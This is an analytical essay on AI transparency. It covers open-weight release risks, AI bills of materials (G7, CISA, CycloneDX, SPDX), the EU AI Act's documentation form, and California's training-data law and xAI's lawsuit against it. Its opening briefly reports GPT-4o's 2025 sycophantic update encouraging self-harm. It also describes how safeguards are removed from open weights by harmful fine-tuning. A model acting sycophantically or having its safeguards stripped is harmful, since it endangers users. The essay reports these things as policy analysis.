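A developer cannot take back published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, but it had no such option with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

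Users can also remove the safeguards. They can switch off a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests, and they can undo a model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. In tests by other researchers, the best defenses against such fine-tuning held for only several hundred steps. Some models have withstood thousands, but Casper and colleagues note that even an attack that long may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. People have already shared thousands of text models with their safeguards deliberately disabled.

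A Class I release makes this even easier. It includes checkpoints from early in training, before the developer teaches the model to refuse anything, so an attacker would have no refusals to remove.

One reply is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which would make the early checkpoints safer too. Researchers have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats this way, and one filtering system used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. But that system also discarded many harmless documents, and a filter applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering also doesn't help much if the user can supply the missing information. A model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them if the user gave it a textbook.

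Casper and colleagues also recommend that developers attack their own models before release and widen access in stages. They knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. Staged access gives a developer time to find problems, but the last stage is as irreversible as an immediate release.

Advocates of release can answer that secrecy has drawbacks too. Clever prompts can get around the safeguards of closed models, and outsiders can study an open model much more thoroughly, as they did with DeepSeek R1. Casper and colleagues accept this benefit and call for more openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. The benefit most easily justifies releasing models such as Olmicro, which would give an attacker little help. Better research is a weak reason to release a model that could make a serious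 attack much easier, because nobody can reverse the release.

The remaining objection is commercial: a competitor can download for free a model that its developer paid to train, and can learn the method from the published data and code. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of their 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days with 1,024 processors at $2 an hour each. That excludes salaries and most of the earlier research.

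Some organizations gain from release anyway. Ai2 gains because its purpose is research. Instella-MoE's developers trained it entirely on AMD chips and, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), released checkpoints from every major stage so that others could build on the work on AMD hardware. A chip maker can profit from a free model that runs on its products. A company that sells access to its model has no such gain, and the more it spent on training, the more it would give away.

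The Model Openness Framework requires developers to release the weights even for Class III, its lowest class. A developer who publishes detailed model and data cards but withholds the weights is therefore unclassified, just like one who publishes nothing.

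## The case for a public record without the weights

Unlike the Model Openness Framework, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries see value in documentation without the weights, and compare it to an ingredient list. A biscuit maker keeps the recipe secret but prints the ingredients on the packet, so someone with a nut allergy can decide whether to eat the biscuit. Similarly, a developer could keep a model's weights private but publish a standard inventory of its origins, training data and main properties.

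The idea comes from ordinary software, where a *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, many of which come from outside the company that sells it. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, sets out what the list should contain and explains its main use. When somebody reports a flaw in a component, a company with complete lists can look up which of its programs use that component, and can ignore the report if none do. Makers of closed software can supply these lists without releasing their source code. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

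An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, to models and datasets. If attackers tampered with a public dataset, a bank could search its AIBOMs for models trained on that dataset. The bank would need accurate entries for the training data, but not access to the models' weights.

### The G7's 50 elements

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published "minimum elements" for an AIBOM, which it calls an SBOM for AI. The agencies of all seven countries took part, together with the European Commission. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency's announcement, credits the Italian and German agencies with negotiating the list. The elements are voluntary, and the agencies state that they "do not create requirements, standards, or legislation". They fall into seven clusters:

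| Cluster | Elements | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself, including its author, date and digital signature |
| System | 9 | The product built around the model, including how it handles users' data |
| Models | 13 | Each model in the product |
| Datasets | 10 | The data used to train and test the models |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the product |
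| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

That makes 50 elements. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, give the total as 48 without explaining how they counted.

The model cluster is the closest thing in the list to a description of a checkpoint. Suppose that an invented company, Northfield, offers a language model called Larch 2 only as an online service. Its entries could be:

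| Model element | What Northfield could write |
|---|---|
| Name | Larch 2 |
| Identifier | A number from Northfield's own register |
| Version | 2.1 |
| Timestamp | September 3, 2026, the date of the latest update |
| Producer | Northfield, and any other company that did part of the training |
| Description | Answers questions in English and French; unreliable at arithmetic; made by training Larch 1 further |
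| Hash value | 64 hexadecimal characters computed from the weights |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 |
| Properties | A transformer (the usual design for language models) with 70 billion parameters |
| Input-output properties | Text and images in, text out; up to 128,000 tokens of context |
| Training properties | A link to a document describing the first training stage on raw text and the later stages on sample answers and human ratings |
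| License | A link to the commercial terms, with a note that the weights are not open |
| External references | Links to research papers and to the system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards |

Northfield could fill in every row without releasing any weights. Only the hash, which would serve as a commitment, has to be computed from the checkpoint. The list doesn't include tensor names or shapes, so the checkpoint's header could also stay secret.

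The agencies describe their examples as illustrative, which leaves Northfield a lot of freedom. Under "properties" they suggest the number of parameters, the architecture and the *hyperparameters* (settings the developer chooses, such as the number of layers). Northfield could give all three in detail or write only "transformer". The hash may cover the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts", so a reader would need to know which of these Northfield hashed.

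The agencies put a model's lineage in its description, together with its capabilities and limitations, rather than in a model element of its own. The metadata cluster has a separate element for relationships between components, which can record that one is "largely derived" from another. A program searching for every descendant of Larch 1 would therefore have to check both places, and the description may contain ordinary prose.

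The ten dataset elements work similarly. Suppose Northfield trained Larch 2 partly on a newspaper archive. It would give the archive's name and identifier, describe the content as news articles, and state that the archive is private and that it used the articles for the first stage of training. Under *provenance*, it would explain that a publisher supplied the articles under a commercial agreement and that Northfield removed duplicates. Under *sensitivity*, it would note that the articles are under copyright and contain personal information. The remaining elements are a hash of the data, the license, statistical properties, and a list of the software and earlier datasets used to make the archive.

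Some of these elements suit certain kinds of data much better than others. The agencies' examples of statistical properties include the mean, variance and skewness, which are informative for a table of blood measurements but not for a collection of web pages. The guidance also doesn't specify how finely a developer should divide its data. Northfield could list a thousand sources separately or group them all into one dataset called "web text", a label too broad to identify any of them.

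The agencies distinguish the record's author from the model's producer, so a hospital that buys access to Larch 2 could write its own record. It could not compute the hash, but the agencies tell authors in that position to mark the value as unknown. They give the same instruction for the version numbers of the model, the whole system and the tool that generated the record. They give no instruction for a developer who knows a value but prefers not to disclose it.

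### Which fields are ready to use

Specialists who had worked on AIBOMs mostly welcomed the list. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, Dmitry Raidman of the security company Cybeats estimated that it covers 80% to 90% of what is needed, although he thought it neglected what happens while a system runs. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber also praised it but questioned how easily organizations could put it into practice. Both have built tools that generate AIBOMs.

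Allan Friedman, who led much of the US government's work on SBOMs, also called it a good document but told CyberScoop, "These aren't the minimum elements." He and Nick Leiserson explained why in a memo published in June by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The US government's first SBOM list, from 2021, set out the data the government considered necessary. The G7 agencies call their elements "not mandatory", so Friedman and Leiserson doubt that the G7 list can serve as a minimum. They also find some elements open-ended, such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties". They object that the agencies wrote the list without the broad public participation that had helped SBOMs gain acceptance.

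The list is voluntary, but that is a weak objection because the general SBOM list doesn't create new requirements either. CISA's July 2026 update describes a baseline that organizations should meet and leaves enforcement to buyers and legislators.

The objection about vagueness is much stronger, and a comparison of the two lists supports it. CISA's list has 17 fields for software of every kind. All 17 have a counterpart in the G7 list: the ten metadata elements, plus the model's name, identifier, version, producer, license, hash value and hash algorithm. Of the six remaining model elements, one is a date and the other five are mostly descriptions or links. So the G7 list is less precise about what is specific to AI than about what applies to any program.

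Friedman and Leiserson propose a shorter list as a starting point. They sort the fields by whether organizations could fill them in consistently today:

| Subject | Achievable now | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Name, version, identifiers, hash or equivalent, license, supplier, original developer, parent models, links to documentation | The model's role in the system |
| Datasets | Name, version or date, location (or a note that the data are private), hash or equivalent, sensitivity, license, supplier, creator, links to documentation | Underlying sources, parent datasets, country of origin, processing history |
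| Use and protection | | Intended and unsuitable uses, security controls and guardrails |

The fields for use and protection need a common vocabulary first. One developer might write "medical advice" and another "clinical decision support" for the same intended use, and a program could not match the two until somebody published a standard set of terms. For security controls, somebody would also have to decide where the list should end. Friedman and Leiserson think a finite list of terms, such as "foundation model" and "adapter", seems possible for a model's role.

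Other fields are hard to fill in because the facts are complicated. Developers often assemble a dataset from sources in many countries, so "country of origin" may have no single answer. A company that receives already filtered data may not know what the filter removed.

The division isn't entirely consistent. Friedman and Leiserson count sensitivity as achievable now, though they acknowledge that no universal set of labels exists. They also accept parent models but not parent datasets, even though they note that a model's ancestry can be hard to state precisely if its developer merged several models or retrained one extensively.

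Their proposal has no field for a model's size, architecture, context length or training method, all of which the G7 list includes. They leave these out because they want an AIBOM to contain only data that help people find and respond to security risks. The omission also makes their list easier for a secretive company to accept, because the model fields would reveal little about the model's design. But a reader who wants to know what kind of model a service uses would learn much less from their list than from a conscientious answer to the G7 list.

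### Recording what is missing

Companies are least willing to fill in some of the most useful fields. Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. These entries will therefore often be missing for the most widely used models.

Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have the author record each gap as a "known unknown". An empty field is ambiguous, because the author may have forgotten it or had nothing to report. An explicit entry shows a buyer which risks nobody has been able to assess. They also hope that visible gaps will gradually shift norms toward disclosure, especially if customers start asking about them.

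CISA goes a step further. Its 2026 list replaces the older "known unknowns" rule, which organizations had found ambiguous, with a distinction between information that the author lacks and information that the author is withholding. The field for a parent model could then have any of these entries:

```
parent model: none
parent model: unknown to the author
parent model: withheld by the author
```

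Northfield would use the first if it had trained Larch 2 from scratch. The hospital might have to use the second, and Northfield would use the third if it wanted to keep the answer secret. In GGUF and in Docker's packages, a missing key could mean any of the three.

An author who follows CISA's rule could still withhold every important field. But the refusals would be explicit, so a program could count them and compare developers. CISA says recipients may treat a record as incomplete if its author withholds essential data, and that authors should have a process for answering questions about security-related information they have removed. A legislature could go further and name the fields that nobody may withhold.

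CISA's list otherwise adds little specific to AI. It applies to AI software, but for additional fields it refers readers to the G7 list and to model and data cards. Its rules also let an SBOM leave out files that are not code. A safetensors checkpoint contains only numbers and a description of them, so an SBOM could arguably list every program library in an AI product and omit the model's weights.

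For closed models, CISA's discussion of online services is more relevant. Every new version of a program should come with a new SBOM, but online services change so often that the records could overwhelm both the sender and the recipient. CISA suggests that customers could request a snapshot from the provider's computers when they need one. Northfield would need a similar arrangement for Larch 2 if it updated the model every week, since a record from March would not describe the model that answered a question in April.

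### CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 list does not prescribe a file format. CISA names CycloneDX and SPDX as the two widely used SBOM formats, and both can also describe AI models. Both are open formats that are developed in public and can be read by ordinary software.

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, and has supported models since version 1.5. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, treats a model as one more type of component. A short record of Larch 2 could be:

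```
{ "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": { "component": {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "Larch 2",
    "version": "2.1",
    "pedigree": { "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "Larch 1" } ] },
    "modelCard": { "modelParameters": {
      "architectureFamily": "transformer",
      "datasets": [
        { "type": "dataset",
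          "name": "Licensed newspaper archive" } ] } } } } }
```

Lineage has a fixed place here, in the `ancestors` list. The list contains components of the same kind as the model itself, so each ancestor can have its own identifier and record. A program could follow the chain from Larch 2 to Larch 1 and on to any earlier model. In the guide's example, the record for a version of Llama 3.2 from the company Unsloth names Meta's original model as the ancestor.

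The format also distinguishes the company that made a model from the one that supplied it. In the guide's record of Qwen-7B, an open-weight model, the manufacturer is Alibaba Cloud and the supplier is Hugging Face. Friedman and Leiserson want both facts because a customer may trust the developer but not the website the file came from.

CycloneDX lets an author describe a dataset inside the model's record instead of linking to it. Its guide recommends this for public model cards whose data must stay private, as in healthcare and finance. The example above describes the newspaper archive this way.

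The guide works less well for private models because most of its examples rely on public addresses. The identifier for Qwen-7B includes the model's location on Hugging Face and a code for the exact version, so anyone can find the files and compare them with the record. For an internal model, the guide suggests that a company register a prefix and use its own numbering. Northfield could do that, but outsiders couldn't use the number to look anything up.

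CycloneDX also lets an author declare a list of parts `complete`. A reader can check that declaration against the files on the website in the Qwen example, but would have to take Northfield's word for it with Larch 2.

SPDX, a project of the Linux Foundation, divides its specification into *profiles*, each covering one subject, such as licensing or security. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how a working group added profiles for AI and datasets to version 3.0, released in April 2024. The AI profile has fields for a model's origin, architecture, training and risks. In January, SPDX (2026) issued a test version of its next release, which extends the format to hardware and services.

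Most of these fields are optional, as in GGUF. SPDX's *AI*, the specification of the AI profile, adds only two conditions to SPDX's general rules. Each model must be linked to one license that its developer declared and one that the record's author concluded actually applies. A record could meet all these requirements and still omit the training data, the architecture and the parent models. Even the two license conditions are easy to overlook. A short example on the SPDX AI Working Group's website gives a model's energy use, a training setting and a test score, but neither license.

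There is therefore a greater shortage of agreed requirements than of places to put the information. Friedman and Leiserson would leave both formats in place and add a common list of required fields that either could carry. A company could then keep the tools it already uses for SBOMs.

Software can produce and test such records, though the tools are still immature. Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026), in *AIGen*, describe automatic generators of standard SPDX records for AI as scarce, and present one that users can extend for different machine-learning frameworks. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate CycloneDX records of public models, then checked that each was valid JSON and contained expected fields such as `specVersion` and `components`. The tool collects its information from a model's Hugging Face page, so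 it could not do the same for Larch 2, and Northfield would have to supply the information itself.

### Internal records first

Friedman and Leiserson want governments to require AIBOMs eventually, but not yet. If several governments and large customers each demanded one before agreeing on its contents, developers would have to rearrange the same facts for every buyer, and customers would receive records their software could not compare. Friedman and Leiserson expect companies would then fight the requirement instead of helping to improve it.

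A government could start by requiring developers to keep an inventory of the models, datasets and software in their products, and to be able to answer questions about them. The rule would not prescribe a format or make developers share the inventory. The payment card industry's security standard already requires companies to keep a similar inventory of their custom software and the outside components in it, but lets them decide the details.

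Customers and regulators could then ask a company to respond to news of a threat, for example by checking whether any of its models used a compromised dataset. They could also ask about a particular component or source. A US law already makes government contractors certify that they do not use hardware components from three named Chinese companies. Similarly, a European customer worried about privacy could ask for a certificate that a model's training data met certain rules, without seeing a list of the data. A developer with trade secrets could provide this much more easily than a full record.

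Developers also benefit from keeping records early, because one who did not write down where a dataset came from in 2026 may be unable to find out in 2028, when a publishing rule takes effect. Friedman and Leiserson add that companies maintaining an inventory would want software to automate the work, and that their experience would show which fields are practical. They know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AIBOMs internally already, possibly because it expects a government requirement.

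The weakness of this first step is that nobody outside the company sees the inventory, so customers have to trust the company that it exists and is good enough. Contract law and penalties for false claims provide some deterrent, and outside certification could too, but Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that a vague rule might not get companies to collect or keep the data. Customers would also have to question each supplier separately whenever a new threat appeared. Friedman and Leiserson therefore think internal tracking alone is inadequate in the long run.

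The draft legislation sets deadlines so that the process doesn't stop after the first step. Within 540 days, an official would have to consult a working group of companies, researchers and civil society, and publish a list of minimum elements. The official would have to consider 21 fields, including the difficult ones on the sources and processing of data, but could leave some out. Within another 180 days, the official would have to order a change to the purchasing rules so that contracts for AI systems include an AIBOM. The process could take about two years, which is a long time in AI, but the internal inventory could be compulsory from the start.

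Friedman and Leiserson also partly answer the objection that a record of a secret model is only the developer's word. If the record is part of a contract and the product differs from it, the difference can itself be a breach, and the customer would not have to prove that it caused harm. A false entry would therefore carry a legal risk that an informal blog post might not, although somebody would still have to discover that it was false.

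This remedy protects customers who have a contract, and neither Friedman and Leiserson nor CISA insists that the record be public. CISA lets suppliers restrict access to authorized parties, as long as those parties can share the data among themselves and use it in their security tools. The case for full publication is strongest for people further down the chain. A clinic might buy a scheduling app from a small company that rents a chatbot running on Larch 2 from a larger one. The clinic has no contract with Northfield and may not know that Northfield is involved. With a public record and the model's name, the clinic could look up the model without asking anyone's permission.

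## The case for giving the record only to regulators and customers

A public record of Larch 2 is open to Northfield's competitors as well as to clinics. One response is to require a detailed record but limit who can read it. A regulator would see nearly everything, a company building on the model would see what it needs for its product, and everyone else would get a summary.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made the commercial argument in a lawsuit against a California law on training data. It says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", a line quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a later motion, which Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* covers, the company complained that the law "hands competitors a roadmap". According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California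 force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI has also told an appeals court that an incomplete list of its sources would still help competitors decide which data to gather.

The argument is much stronger for some metadata fields than for others. A rival that learned of Northfield's newspaper archive could approach the same publisher, but it would gain nothing from Larch 2's release date.

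Restricting access could also improve security, because a detailed list of websites could show an attacker where to plant text that would corrupt the next model. But outsiders could use the same list to judge whether someone had already done so. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, counts this among the public's reasons for wanting the list. With enough time and skill, an official bound to secrecy could make that judgment without helping the attacker.

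### The Model Documentation Form

The EU's AI Act takes this approach to *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53 requires a developer to keep technical documentation for national regulators and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The developer must also give a different set of information to *downstream providers*, the companies that build their own products on its model. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way.

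The code's transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, includes a form for all this information. The *Model Documentation Form* has boxes beside each field that mark its intended recipients. Suppose that Northfield trained Larch 2, with its 70 billion parameters, on 5.2 trillion tokens. Some of its entries could be:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
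|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.0 × 10¹⁰ | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
| Size of training data | 5.2 × 10¹² tokens | 5 × 10¹² tokens | Not included |
| Computation used for training | 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations | Not included |
| Training time | 63 days, or 6.3 × 10⁴ chip-days | 1 to 3 months | Not included |
| Energy used for training | 2.1 × 10³ megawatt-hours | 2.1 × 10³ megawatt-hours | Not included |
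| Computation used to generate 100,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations | Not included |
| Model authenticity | Web address of the service | Web address of the service | Not included |

The AI Office gets the parameter count and the training computation to at least two significant figures. National authorities get a range for the parameter count and an order of magnitude for the training computation. Downstream providers get only the parameter range. The ranges are least informative for the biggest models, because the top one, "more than 1 trillion", covers both a model with 1.1 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion.

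Precise figures let the AI Office check one entry against another. Training a standard transformer takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 5.2 trillion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If Northfield entered 20 billion parameters with the same token and operation counts, the entries would be inconsistent and an official could ask why.

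The ranges for national authorities presumably protect trade secrets, but other fields partly undo that protection. A standard transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each token it generates. A national official could divide 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations by 2 × 100,000 tokens and recover the parameter count of 70 billion, which the record gives them only as a range. The result is approximate because long texts require extra operations and some designs use only part of their weights for each token. An official who knows roughly which chips Northfield used could also use the energy figure to estimate the training computation much more precisely than to an order of magnitude. Anyone who limits the precision of individual fields has to consider what readers can work out by combining them.

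Of the form's fields, *Model authenticity* comes closest to a commitment. Northfield must provide evidence of the model's origin and authenticity "where available". The examples are a secure hash for a model distributed as files and a web address for a model offered as a service. Northfield offers Larch 2 only online, so it could enter the address where customers send their questions.

The address doesn't identify a checkpoint, because Northfield could replace the weights and keep the same address. A hash would reveal the change, and the G7 list already has a field for one. The form's two kinds of evidence are only examples, so Northfield could include a hash but wouldn't need one to comply.

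Downstream providers do not receive this field. Those that use an online service lose little, because they already know its address. A company that licenses a model's files and runs them on its own computers has more use for a hash to check its copy, but would have to ask the developer for one.

The form can also omit part of a model's lineage. In the *model dependencies* field, which all three groups see, a developer lists the models it modified or trained further, but only those already on the market. If Northfield had built Larch 2 from a Larch 1 that never left the company, the correct entry would be "N/A", the same as for a model trained from scratch. Models that generated training data for Larch 2 belong in another field, which downstream providers don't see.

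Downstream providers mostly receive what they need to connect the model to a product, such as the inputs it accepts, the hardware and software it requires, and its intended uses. They also get a description of the architecture, with a recommended length of 20 words. On training data, they get the types of media, a general description of how the developer processed the data, and ticked boxes for broad kinds of source. The newspaper archive would appear as a tick in the box for private datasets obtained from third parties. If a bank built a product on Larch 2 and then heard that attackers had tampered with a public dataset, it could learn from the form only that Northfield had used public datasets of some kind.

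### Requests, confidentiality and fines

Northfield would have to give downstream providers their part of the form without being asked. The bank could then request anything else it needed to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. Under the code, Northfield should answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional, but it can still protect its trade secrets, so it might refuse to answer the bank's question about the dataset.

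The AI Office receives information from the form only when it asks for it, and national authorities have to ask through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary for the officials' tasks at the time. Northfield could therefore hold the most precise version of the record for years before any official reads it.

Developers who sign the code must update the documentation when the model changes and keep the old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. If Northfield released Larch 2 in September 2026, an investigator in 2031 could ask for the original entries as well as the current ones. The developer has to preserve this history because officials are not allowed to keep their own archive. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, they must delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer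 need it for its original purpose.

Article 78 also requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to keep what they receive secure. They may share it with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee confidentiality. The European Commission's *Recital 167* justifies confidentiality as a way to support trustful cooperation between authorities. Confidentiality probably also makes developers more candid, since their precise answers to officials shouldn't reach competitors.

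The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Under *Article 101* on the European Commission's website, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €300 million for one with a turnover of €10 billion. The Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, or for refusing to give the Commission access to its model for evaluation.

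These powers go well beyond the contract remedy that Friedman and Leiserson describe, because a regulator can act against a false entry without waiting for a customer to discover it and complain. How often the AI Office will use them is uncertain. The European Commission (2026) says the office prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" and will use its formal powers only when these are not enough.

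### The public summary of training data

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act also requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office. This applies even to developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source license, most of whom are exempt from the documentation duties. Weights reveal little about the training data, so it makes sense not to exempt these developers from the summary as well.

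The summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise their rights. Under one of the Act's recitals, it should also be "generally comprehensive rather than technically detailed". *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) examines how the Commission's July 2025 template balances these aims. A developer must identify the main public or licensed collections it used, but can describe private data in more general terms. Margoni and King expect too little disclosure, because the template relies on narrative descriptions and leaves many choices to the developer. The bank might find its compromised dataset in the summary if it was one of the main public collections, but a smaller one could be missing.

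### Which facts are trade secrets

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Margoni and King argue that large training datasets often fail this test. Common Crawl, for example, is a collection of web pages that anyone can download. They think a private set of annotated medical images is much more likely to qualify. So is the method for choosing data, such as a program that selects which pages a web crawler keeps. The public summary does not have to include that method.

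They also consider it unlikely that a rival could work out the recipe from a list of datasets, since many different recipes could produce a similar list. This argument is convincing for a broad summary but less so for a complete list, because a rival that had the complete list would not need the recipe. The directive also protects the particular way known parts are combined, so a selection of public sources can be secret. According to Hattingh, xAI similarly claims that its secret lies in its judgments about which datasets to use and how.

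Showing that information is a genuine trade secret does not settle who may see it. Margoni and King rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a case in which a credit-scoring company had refused to explain fully how it used a person's data. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company invoking trade secrets must still give the disputed information to an authority or court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. In an earlier case about public contracts, the court held that officials must make a bidder justify a claim that information is secret, and must disclose the essential content in neutral form as far as possible.

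Margoni and King want the AI Office to apply the same procedure to training-data summaries. If Northfield wanted to leave its newspaper archive out of its summary, it would have to show that naming the archive would reveal a real trade secret. The AI Office would give reasons for its decision, and either side could challenge the decision. If Northfield won, it would still have to publish general facts such as the kind of source, its language and the period it covers.

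The two judgments concern personal data and public contracts, and the AI Act does not itself set out such a procedure, so this is an argument about how courts should read the Act. The argument does address a real weakness, because developers who decide for themselves what is secret have a strong incentive to claim too much. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) also identifies this problem in its discussion of the Act. Margoni and King acknowledge that officials would need enough staff to review the claims. Without them, a developer could maintain a weak claim just because no one had reviewed it yet.

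### California's laws and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013, which xAI is challenging, has no confidential tier. Since January 1, 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which may be a range), any cleaning of the data, and whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material. The law covers systems released since January 2022 and has no exemption for trade secrets. Far more people can read the summary than the EU form, but it covers far fewer subjects and does not have to include a parameter count, a figure for computation or a hash.

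SB 53, another California law, requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they would reduce catastrophic risks, but explicitly exempts trade secrets. Hattingh expects laws like SB 53 to survive legal challenges more easily than AB 2013, partly because of this exemption and partly because the public has a more urgent interest in preventing mass deaths than in knowing what a dataset contains. But he adds that the exemption also creates problems. For example, a developer can disclose less by describing more of its work as secret.

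xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, and published a brief summary of its own the next day. Its main trade-secret argument rests on the US Constitution's ban on taking private property without compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can count as property for this purpose. Publishing a secret destroys it, whereas a company that shows it to a regulator in confidence still has it, and this is the best legal reason for a confidential tier.

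A legislature that wants publication can reduce the difficulty by announcing the rule early. In *Monsanto*, a pesticide maker had given test data to a federal agency, and the Court found that disclosure could be a taking only if the company had submitted the data while the law promised confidentiality. Companies that know a record will be public can decide whether to enter the market on those terms. Hattingh therefore considers AB 2013 weakest where it applies retroactively to models released since 2022, because their developers can no longer make that choice. But he doubts xAI could reasonably have expected such a new industry to stay free of disclosure rules.

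xAI's trade-secret claim failed at the first stage because the company had not identified a secret. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. But xAI had conceded that many AI developers use overlapping datasets, and had not alleged that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Hattingh had argued earlier that a developer with a clever way of filtering data could tell the public that it filters its data without revealing how. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries of this general kind.

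xAI's free-speech claim came closer to success. The company argues that AB 2013 unconstitutionally forces it to speak. Bernal treated the summaries as probably *commercial speech*, which US courts protect less strongly than political speech, because they help customers choose between products. California still has to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his conclusion that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but not a likelihood.

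The "no more extensive than necessary" test could favor confidential records. Hattingh thinks disclosure to regulators might plausibly satisfy some of the public interest, and xAI could argue that California should have chosen that option. California has a good answer, since its stated purpose is to help people choose between AI systems, and they cannot compare records that only officials may read. A reporting law might still face free-speech challenges. Lawfare notes that in 2024 the same federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, blocked a California law that made social media companies report on their content moderation policies.

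The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the lawsuit, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins. Meanwhile, developers have to publish their summaries.

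### People without access

The clinic from the earlier example would get almost nothing from the EU form. It buys a finished scheduling app and does not build a product on Larch 2, so it is not a downstream provider. Journalists, university researchers and people whose work is in the training data are in the same position. They can read the public summary, but they cannot compare it with the confidential entries or learn whether the AI Office has ever requested those entries.

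Several groups have made this objection in xAI's case. A brief from AI researchers and two organizations, summarized in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), argues that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data. If the undisclosed data included the questions from a published test, for instance, the model's score on that test would be misleading. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the large developers as gatekeepers of what the public can learn about their systems. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), one of the two organizations behind the brief, also objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secret.

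Defenders of confidential records can reply that most outsiders could not check a public record of a secret model either, but the AI Office can demand documents, ask for access to the model and fine a developer that misleads it. Developers would probably also give officials more precise figures than they would publish.

The reply is convincing for facts that an official knows to look for, such as the parameter count or the amount of computation. It is less convincing for training data, because the person best able to spot a problem may be the author of a test or the owner of a stolen manuscript, and the AI Office doesn't know who they are. Hattingh compares this to a food ingredient that scientists find is toxic only after years of use. If the ingredient was on the label, people can find out whether they ate it. An official who had seen a confidential list would have to learn of the discovery,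 remember the list or request it again, and decide to warn the public.

The AI Office could keep the entries confidential and still publish which models' records it had requested and which fields it had compared with the models themselves. The clinic would then at least know whether anyone had checked the record.

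## The case that a file's description cannot show how a model behaves

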